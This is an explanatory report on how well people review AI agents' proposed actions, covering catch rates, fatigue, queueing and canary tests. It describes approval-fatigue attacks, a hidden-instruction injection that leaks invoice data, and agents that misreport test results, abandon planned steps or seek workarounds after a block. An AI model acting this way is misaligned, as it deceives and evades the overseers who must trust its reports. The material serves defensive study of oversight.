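In most of these experiments, people who reject the advice still finish the task by giving another answer. A reviewer at an approval gate can only veto, which leaves the job unfinished, so disagreeing has a greater downside than in the laboratory. Bad advice was also common in the experiments, at 40% for the alien doctors (counting second-best medicines) and 8% for the face matchers. Harmful proposals from an agent are probably much rarer, which makes them easier to miss.

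Evidence is also harder to reach when people review an agent's actions. In the alien-doctor task, everything participants needed was on the screen, and the AI's explanation pointed to the rule worth checking. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's plans, tool calls and intermediate results are spread over components that can change or disappear, and that agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned. A hurried reviewer may check a command against an explanation from the same system that wrote it.

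Reviewers also rarely form their own answer first, because the agent has chosen the command before they start to think about it. They are in the same position as the participants who saw the advice with the puzzle, the only group whose overreliance clearly rose under time pressure. One possible form of friction is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the proposal, but it isn't obvious what they would commit to. Participants in the alien-doctor puzzle had five medicines to choose from, whereas a user who asks an agent to clean up old branches may have no particular command in mind, and may have handed over the job to avoid thinking of one.

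## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

The most direct evidence is the test with paid testers mentioned in the opening section, which Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 people for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

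Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The testers rarely caught anything the automatic reviewer had missed. Both blocked 137 commands, the automatic reviewer alone blocked another 800, the testers alone blocked 6, and 110 got past both. If a person had also checked every command the automatic reviewer allowed, the catch rate in this test would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

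### Did the testers tire?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic says the command appeared "partway through each session" but not whether its position was random.

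The position matters because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Suppose that careful testers always catch 25% of dangerous commands and fast clickers always catch 5%. An early group with 60% careful testers would catch

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%

If only fast clickers reached their fiftieth prompt, the late group would catch 5%, and the numbers would match Anthropic's even though nobody had become less careful. Random placement would remove much of this problem, but testers who finished before the fiftieth prompt would still be missing from the late group. Fatigue is still a likely explanation because people often tune out repeated warnings, but the size of the drop is less certain.

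Anthropic mentions no deadline. Paid testers may still have hurried to finish the job, but the study didn't vary how much time they had. The decline is therefore evidence about repetition and can't show what effect time pressure adds.

The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Some may have approved the command because they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Real users have more reason to be careful, and they know which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and Anthropic's chart describes them as paid developers. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless requests, so we can't tell whether they had trouble distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or were reluctant to refuse requests in general.

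### What users do in their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. An earlier article from Anthropic reported 93%, but the two figures may cover different users and prompts, so the approval rate may not have actually risen. If harmful actions were as rare as in the opening section's example, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts.

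Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That is probably part of the reason, since a plan is easier to understand than a shell command. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so many of these rejections have nothing to do with danger. Even when a user approves a plan, the agent may not follow it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' plans with logs of what the agents did and found that the agents abandoned about a quarter of the planned steps.

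Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program to run, and such a program can do almost anything. The 97% figure covers only the requests that still reach a person. Users refuse very few of these, even though their rules tend to cover familiar commands and so leave the less familiar ones for review.

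Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

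Users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the safety system flags each kind of session. If it flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have more serious harm per session despite its lower percentage. Attempts that auto mode blocks might also trigger flags without causing harm, which would lower its percentage. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer, but it suggests that people also let serious harm through when their own work is at stake.

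### Where "one in three" comes from

A much more favorable figure is also cited, that people miss about a third of risky commands. It comes from *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a scalex.dev blog post about a browser game. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake. Across more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per run, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

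About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players' task was to find them. Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code, and saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. People are slower to report a target when targets are rare, as in the search experiments described earlier. Game players had good reason to refuse quickly, and they blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% blocked the deletion of a folder of temporary build files, and 59% blocked a change that made the project download packages from an internal server. Just over a third of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

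The players were in a hurry and still caught almost five times as large a share as Anthropic's testers, who had no known deadline. Time pressure therefore can't explain why the testers did so badly. People's expectations about what they will find seem to matter more. The game was always timed, though, so the players might have caught even more with extra time.

Some of the players' mistakes look like the effects of hurry. Players missed only 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of attempts to read things the agent shouldn't, such as a file of cloud passwords. They most often missed "npm run analyze", which 65% approved. This command runs a script stored elsewhere in the project, so players couldn't tell from its name what the script does. The agent's history, displayed just above the request, showed that the script would send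 data to an outside address, but the players who approved it apparently didn't read that. Players missed 53% of the threats hidden behind script names like this one, compared with 28% of other attacks that steal data or run hostile code.

Misses became less common over the first few commands of a run and more common again towards the end. Fatigue seems an unlikely cause after only about ten decisions. As scalex.dev suggests, players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

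### Better evidence, slower decisions

Reviewers without a deadline also approve harmful actions when the request leaves out the important facts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

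Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half about malicious proposals. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval prompt. The simplest briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the third but explained how they were connected, for example by stating that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

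The catch rate rose from 45% with the simplest prompt to 76% with the fullest. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The catch rate with the fullest prompt was about eight points higher than with the plain log, but the uncertainty ranged from 20 points higher to about four points lower. Volunteers also took about twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the simplest, so a reviewer in a hurry might not get the benefit. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra facts from that of the extra time, because people need time to read the facts.

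Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 60% of the overreaching ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

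The table brings together the measured catch rates. For Yan, "harmful" means overreach, which is milder than the dangers in the other studies.

| Study and type of request | Share of harmful proposals | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |
| scalex.dev, timed game | 34% | About 66% | Not reported | Not reported |
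| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 50% | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 50% | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, connected facts | 50% | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% | 8 seconds |

Reviewers caught a far smaller share of harmful actions in the only study where harm was rare, which is also the study closest to ordinary use. Catch rates are probably much lower at real approval gates than in studies where a third or half of the proposed actions are harmful. Hossain and colleagues make the same point about their own results.

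Yan's catch rate, 60% overall, also varied widely between actions. Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People may have noticed some of the overreach and welcomed it, so an approval wasn't necessarily a failure of attention. Without the airport call, the catch rate would be 68%.

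Showing people fewer requests did not help them block more overreach in this experiment. In a second group, a model automatically approved 8 of the 18 actions and left the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing the number could still help people who face hundreds.

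A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the assistant's overreaching actions. For most rules they chose "ask me", and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel safe enough to relax, but Yan didn't test this. Some of the difference may come from recruitment, because late in the study all new participants went into this group.

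### What practitioners say about their own reviews

None of these studies compared people who had a deadline with people who didn't. The best available evidence on the effect of time pressure in daily work is what reviewers say about themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, so the wording of the question makes a large difference.

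Several interviewees blamed deadlines for weaker reviews. One described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything", but would test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These reasons were combined in a single answer option, so the share due to time alone is unknown.

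Practitioners also say they save their attention for requests that look dangerous. About 77% look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so for unexpected requests. Reviewers who rely on this shortcut would miss the disguised scripts in the game.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible reason for the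 gap is that people who approve freely run into more problems.

Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. But developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

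Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### When the tests pass but the code is wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested that shortcut in the laboratory. They had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the supplied tests. The researchers had warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers reviewed the code after the agent had written it, and could edit it or question the agent.

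Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Skill with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defects they had found, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes would have revealed the missed ones.

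Most people who missed a defect didn't seem to realise it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which people say they review carefully. In an interview before the experiment, one AI user said that when they were really busy, they might not even realise they were working mindlessly.

Better displays can make this overconfidence worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people the steps an agent had taken. As Hossain and colleagues describe the study, one design helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Supervising agents as they worked had mixed results in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which used websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision helped people avoid some of the tricks, but they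 had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and they became more vulnerable to tricks outside the agent's immediate path.

Reading only the agent's closing report is faster, but according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, these reports mention only about one in eleven of the actions an agent took. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, but the log showed no test being run.

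A visible failure made people more careful in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11.

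## How much time does a review need?

No study seems to have established a minimum time for reviewing an AI agent's actions, and no single figure could suit both renaming a file and paying a supplier. But we can estimate the time from the steps involved. A reviewer has to read the request, find any facts it leaves out, work out what the action will do, and answer.

### Reading sets a floor

Reading is the easiest part to estimate. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most fall between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word request takes

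60 / 240 × 60 seconds = 15 seconds

A fast reader needs about 12 seconds to read the request, and a slow one about 21. Someone who approves it after two seconds has had time to read eight words. Reading all of it in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites a review which concluded that nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even scanning the text for particular words would take more than five seconds at the 650 words a minute that an older theory gives for scanning.

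This floor applies only to text that is new to the reviewer, because someone who has read the same request ten times can recognise it at a glance. A reading speed of 238 words a minute is probably too fast for commands, because a command has few words but a single character can change which files it deletes.

Reading time may explain some of the mistakes in the browser game about approving commands. Each game lasted 60 seconds, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, so players had about six seconds for each decision, enough to read 24 words. The history shown above the most-missed command contained a harmless-looking sentence of 13 words, followed by the script that sent data to an outside address. Reading that sentence alone would have taken more than half of the six seconds.

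### Looking things up and thinking

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers spent more time on longer prompts and understood somewhat more. They answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with a short description of the action and 77% with a full log, which took more than twice as long. When the prompt explained how the facts were connected, they answered 82% correctly and were about five seconds faster than with the log. A better display can therefore save time, but reviewers still needed about half a minute when every relevant fact was on the screen. Opening another window to check something would have taken longer.

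People who receive fewer requests may spend longer on each. In Yan's experiment, participants who saw only the 10 actions a model had passed on to them took about 12 seconds per action, compared with 8 for those who saw all 18. The 10 were probably harder to judge, so this doesn't prove that a shorter list made people more careful.

Checking a whole finished task takes minutes. In the last experiment of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered a research question correctly. Half the answers were wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes. Participants took a little under four minutes on average and were right about three-quarters of the time. With the standard display, correctly rejecting an answer took them about four and a half minutes. Code review can take longer. In the experiment described earlier,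 the programmers who found silent defects in an agent's code spent almost 11 minutes on the task, including the repair.

The best evidence on the effects of cutting review time comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used data on more than a million applications to follow individual examiners through their careers. Each step up the pay scale reduces the hours an examiner gets per application by 10 to 15%. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, and some promotions don't affect the hours, which helps separate the effect of time from the effects of seniority and easier cases.

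As patent examiners' review time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The inventions they approved were also less likely to get patents from the European and Japanese offices, so some of the extra grants were probably mistakes. Reviewing a patent application is very different from reviewing a shell command, but these were trained professionals doing their normal jobs, and even 19 hours was too short for some of the checks.

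The table gives rough estimates, in seconds, for each part of a review at an approval gate. Only the reading times are based directly on research, so a team should replace the rest with its own measurements.

| Request | Reading | Finding facts | Judging consequences | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one project file (20 words) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 seconds |
| Action with one fact to look up (60 words) | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 45 seconds |
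| Delete branches on a shared server (60 words) | 15 | 120 | 40 | 5 | 3 minutes |
| Change a live payment system (300 words) | 75 | 360 | 150 | 15 | 10 minutes |

### From seconds to a queue

A review time is only realistic if the reviewer has enough hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in some period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewer has. At 45 seconds each, 60 requests take 45 minutes, or 75% of an hour. Anthropic says that permission prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Two hundred of them at 45 seconds each would take two and a half hours.

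Staying under the limit doesn't prevent delays, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. The reviewer may have nothing to do for five minutes and then get six requests at once, and can't use the idle minutes to work ahead. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around their average (an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones). The average time from request to answer is then

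W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, and μ is the number the reviewer could finish in an hour of non-stop work. At 45 seconds per request, μ is 80. With 60 requests an hour, W is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes. With 76, W is 1/4 of an hour, or 15 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average time to an answer | Unanswered after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
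| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 4% |
| 60 | 75% | 3 minutes | 19% |
| 70 | 88% | 6 minutes | 43% |
| 76 | 95% | 15 minutes | 72% |
| 79 | 99% | 60 minutes | 92% |

Going from 60 to 76 requests increases the work by only about a quarter, but it makes the average delay five times as long. At 80 or more, the queue keeps growing.

This gives a busy reviewer a strong reason to hurry. At 76 requests an hour, shortening each review from 45 seconds to 44 reduces the average time to an answer from 15 minutes to about 10. Shortening it to 30 seconds reduces the average to less than a minute and a half. Everyone waiting notices the improvement immediately. The damage that the drift-diffusion model predicts from shallower review may take weeks to appear, and nobody may connect it with the time saved.

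Some of the saving may also be temporary. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a model in which an AI's draft that passes review with an error can come back later as rework, which uses the same people's time. The model also allows review times to vary more or less than in the simple formula. If 90% of requests take 20 seconds and 10% take four and a half minutes, the average is still 45 seconds. But with 60 requests an hour, the average time to an answer rises from 3 minutes to 5, because short requests wait behind long ones. Sending the long reviews to a different person would help.

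Adding a second reviewer helps even more. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives the formula for several reviewers who share one queue. At 76 requests an hour, a second reviewer cuts the average time to an answer from 15 minutes to about one. *SARC* also notes that a company has to choose which actions need a person's decision and how many reviewers to employ together, because the first choice determines the length of the queue.

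These formulas assume that requests keep arriving however long the queue is. But a stopped agent can't send another request until it gets an answer, so long delays leave agents idle. Take the six agents from the opening section, which each work for about five minutes between requests, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each request. If these times vary randomly as before, an agent waits 2.4 minutes on average for an answer, and the reviewer finishes about 48 requests an hour. With twelve agents, the average wait is 7 minutes and the reviewer finishes about 60 an hour. Doubling the number of agents increases the number of reviewed actions by less than a quarter, and the agents spend more than half their time waiting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among its concerns about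 such systems.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In queueing models, review quality stays constant however many reviews a person does. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reviews get worse with each request after a certain number. The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, many deliberately difficult. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer, while the rest ran automatically.

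Turan assigned these costs to the program's decisions:

| Label | Runs automatically | Goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Letting all 125 actions run would give a total penalty of 52 × 5 + 31 × 50 = 1,810. Sending them all to the reviewer would give 42 + 31 = 73. With these values, the lowest-penalty policy Turan found was to send almost everything to a person. But the table has no penalty for a reviewer's mistake, which amounts to assuming the reviewer never makes one.

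The second part of the model drops that assumption. The reviewer's reliability at review number n, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, and then reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 50% at the fiftieth review and stays at 20% from the sixty-fifth on. Turan then varied the escalation rate, the share of actions that go to a person, and counted how many dangerous actions got through, either because they ran automatically or because the reviewer missed them.

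| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests, 42% of dangerous actions get through if 64% of all actions are sent for review, compared with 57% if every action is sent. Each request beyond that capacity lowers the reviewer's chance of catching harm in every later request by two percentage points, until that chance reaches its minimum. So an extra request is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent more harm than it causes the reviewer to miss later.

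Turan acknowledges assuming this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The result therefore shows that more review can make a system less safe, but a team can't use it to find its own limit. If reviewers tired only slightly, sending everything to them could still be best. The curve also starts from perfect reliability, whereas Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. In Turan's model, the reviewer also never recovers, even after a break.

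The percentages count all 83 actions that were not safe as dangerous, although 52 of these only needed someone's approval and a good reviewer might well have allowed them. They also seem to depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly, about 52% would get through under the formula when the reviewer sees everything, rather than 57%.

On review time, the model's biggest gap is that reliability depends only on the number of reviews. In the model, a reviewer who spends two seconds on each request is as reliable as one who spends two minutes. A realistic model would need both the number of reviews and the time spent on each, and nobody appears to have measured them together at approval gates.

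Turan also used the model to simulate an attack in which someone hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the program sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If it sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to miss anything. With 250, the attack works about 80% of the time under either policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates real attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

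### Fix the time first, then the number

These models imply that teams should first decide how much review time each kind of request needs, based on its complexity and how much damage a mistake could do, and then limit the number of requests to what reviewers have time for. Many teams probably let the agents determine the number of requests instead, and divide the reviewer's time among them.

Suppose a full-time reviewer keeps a quarter of each hour free to absorb busy periods, which leaves 2,700 seconds for reviews. Two changes to a live payment system at 10 minutes each and five branch deletions at 3 minutes each take 2,100 seconds. The remaining 600 seconds are enough for 13 simple requests at 45 seconds each. The reviewer can handle at most 20 requests in that hour, compared with 60 if all of them were simple.

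Most reviewers of coding agents have other work to do. A programmer who can spare 10 minutes an hour has time for 13 requests at 45 seconds each, or three branch deletions. If the agents send more requests than that, the programmer can pause some agents, bring in another reviewer, or require approval for fewer actions. Spending less time on each request would also make room for more of them, but it would lower the standard for what counts as a review.

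When the agent's mistakes are easy to undo, one check can cover several steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate the best points for checks from the time needed to confirm correct work, find an error, and redo everything after it. More frequent checks take more time but leave less to redo after an error. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks at the calculated points reduced task completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

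Their model assumes that a person who checks will recognise when something is wrong, and that time is the only loss. These assumptions suit filling a shopping cart or editing an image. A deletion or a payment needs its own check beforehand, because redoing the step won't bring back the data or the money.

The time allowed for review also has to be separate from the time before a request expires. If a request expires after 15 minutes and spends 14 of them in the queue, the reviewer has one minute left for a review that takes three. Opening the request should start the review clock and stop the expiry clock.

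### What should happen when time runs out?

If nobody answers, the program can refuse the action, keep waiting, or go ahead. This choice can affect a large share of requests. In the simple queue with a five-minute limit, about 19% would expire at 60 requests an hour and 72% at 76. (The real shares would be somewhat lower, because expired requests would leave the queue and shorten it for the others.)

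Going ahead is the hardest option to defend. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, and D the cost of refusing a harmless action. Going ahead is better than refusing only if

p × H < (1 − p) × D

If 1% of actions are harmful, letting an action go ahead makes sense only if the loss from a harmful action (H) is less than 99 times the loss from a needless refusal (D). If a needless refusal wastes five minutes, for example, a harmful action would have to waste less than about eight hours. The chance of harm may be higher than 1% for requests that expire, because reviewers may put off the ones they find confusing.

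An attacker could also exploit this default. If the queue were long enough, the malicious action would be approved when its timer ran out, without the attacker having to tire the reviewer as in Turan's simulation. If an action is too urgent to wait for a person, such as cutting off a server that is leaking data, it is better to authorise it in advance than to let a timer approve it.

When approval is the default, a shortage of time can lead to approvals, as it does in the US patent system. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner gives reasons for rejecting it. As Frakes and Wasserman point out, an examiner who runs out of time before finding those reasons is supposed to grant the patent. Writing a notice of allowance also takes less work than writing even a weak rejection. An approval gate creates a similar incentive if approving takes one keypress and refusing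 requires a typed explanation, even if the gate automatically refuses when time runs out.

Refusal is a sensible default for most risky actions, but it also keeps agents from finishing some harmless tasks. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used an automatic gate that blocked any action it didn't have enough evidence to judge. One agent finished 83% of its harmless tasks when the gate had complete records and 77% when some were missing.

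A refusal can also lead the agent to try something worse. Anthropic describes a case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer stopped it. An agent that treats an expired request like any other failure might look for a similar workaround, so the program should tell it that nobody has answered yet and that it must not try to get the same result another way.

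Waiting is often better than refusing when a delay does little harm. The branch deletion could wait until the next morning while the agent works on something else. In the meantime, though, a colleague might add a day's work to one of the branches, or a new branch might match the agent's pattern. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action the reviewer saw and checking again if its details change. If a request has waited for hours, the program should also refresh the list of affected branches before the reviewer decides, then check that the list is still current just before it runs the command.

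## How can rubber-stamping be detected?

A high approval rate can result from rubber-stamping or from careful review of mostly safe proposals. Managers who suspect rubber-stamping usually check this rate first because every approval gate can record it. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it.

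Approval rate alone can't distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, a careful reviewer who refuses 8 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones approves 97.2%. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 28 at random has the same approval rate and will probably catch none of the harmful ones.

A rising approval rate is a little more informative than a high one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time or as its work gets more complex. But the rate can also change because a newer model makes fewer mistakes, or because users write rules to allow certain commands, which changes the mix of requests they still review. Comparing the start and end of the same afternoon avoids most of these problems, although the agent's tasks may still differ.

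### What the log records

Most gates can also record how long the reviewer took to answer each request. An approval that came faster than anyone could read the request is a clear warning of rubber-stamping if the text was new to the reviewer.

A fixed cut-off, such as five seconds, treats every reviewer alike. Wu and colleagues had a similar problem when they screened their survey for careless answers. The completion times seemed to fall into two groups, so they fitted a mixture model, which assumes that the times come from two overlapping bell curves on a logarithmic scale and estimates the centre, width and size of each. Suppose one reviewer's approval times cluster around 1.5 seconds and 20 seconds, with half in each cluster and a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural logarithms for both. The dividing line then falls at √(1.5 × 20), or about 5.5 seconds, and an approval after 4 seconds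 has a 91% chance of belonging to the fast cluster.

The cluster of fast responses may include sound approvals of familiar commands, and the slow cluster will include times when the reviewer was away or distracted.

Review time that doesn't rise with risk is a stronger sign of rubber-stamping. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a request to rename a file and four seconds on a request to change a payment system probably isn't examining the payment change. But risky requests also tend to be longer, so someone who reads every request without evaluating it will still take longer on the risky ones. The analysis should therefore compare requests of similar length. It also needs accurate risk scores. If the program rates a dangerous script disguised as a harmless one as safe, a reviewer who studies it for a minute will look inefficient.

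Logs can show whether the reviewer opened the details. If the list of branches to be deleted is behind a link and the reviewer approves without opening it, they almost certainly didn't know what they were deleting, unless they had seen the list elsewhere. Opening the link is much weaker evidence that they did know. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how well people thought they were doing at oversight, what they did, and what they caught. Many who missed defects had run checks, but these were too generic to reveal the problem, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it.

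Asking for a typed reason has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who is tired of explaining approvals can have a chatbot write the reason. Wu and colleagues excluded one survey response that gave identical ratings across five sets of questions and included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that a chatbot wrote the answer.

One way to detect rubber-stamping is to check afterwards what share of a reviewer's refusals were right. The share was 29% (8 of 28) for the careful reviewer and about 1% for the person who refused at random, although both had the same approval rate. However, a reviewer who refuses one obviously wrong deletion and approves everything else scores 100%. The measure also requires someone to judge actions that never happened, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

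An expert could instead re-examine a sample of approvals, but harmful actions are too rare for this to work well. The careful reviewer let through 2 harmful actions among 972 approvals, so a sample of 100 has about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of them. Even if the reviewer approved everything, a sample of 100 would contain one harmful action on average.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the agent's side of the log. If developers train a model on people's approvals, it may learn to write whatever tired people accept. One sign would be explanations that get more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer gets more tired.

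### Planting fake dangers

Harmful actions are rare, so there are few chances to see whether a reviewer would catch one. Planting test items among the real actions creates more chances. Mitchell and colleagues call these items canaries and regard a missed one as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has declined.

To test a reviewer at an approval gate, the program could wait until the agent asks to run an ordinary command, hold that request back, and show the reviewer an imitation of a dangerous one. Nothing runs, whatever the reviewer answers, and the agent never learns of the test. The program records the answer, tells the reviewer that it was a test, and then shows the real request. If each person is tested several times at random moments, the results can also show whether individuals tire. The study with paid testers couldn't show this because it gave each person only one dangerous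 command.

Airport security has tested screeners this way for more than two decades. Threat image projection software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, they see a message that the threat was artificial and check the bag again without it. If they let the bag through, they see a message that they missed a threat. Airports use the results to measure catch rates and train staff.

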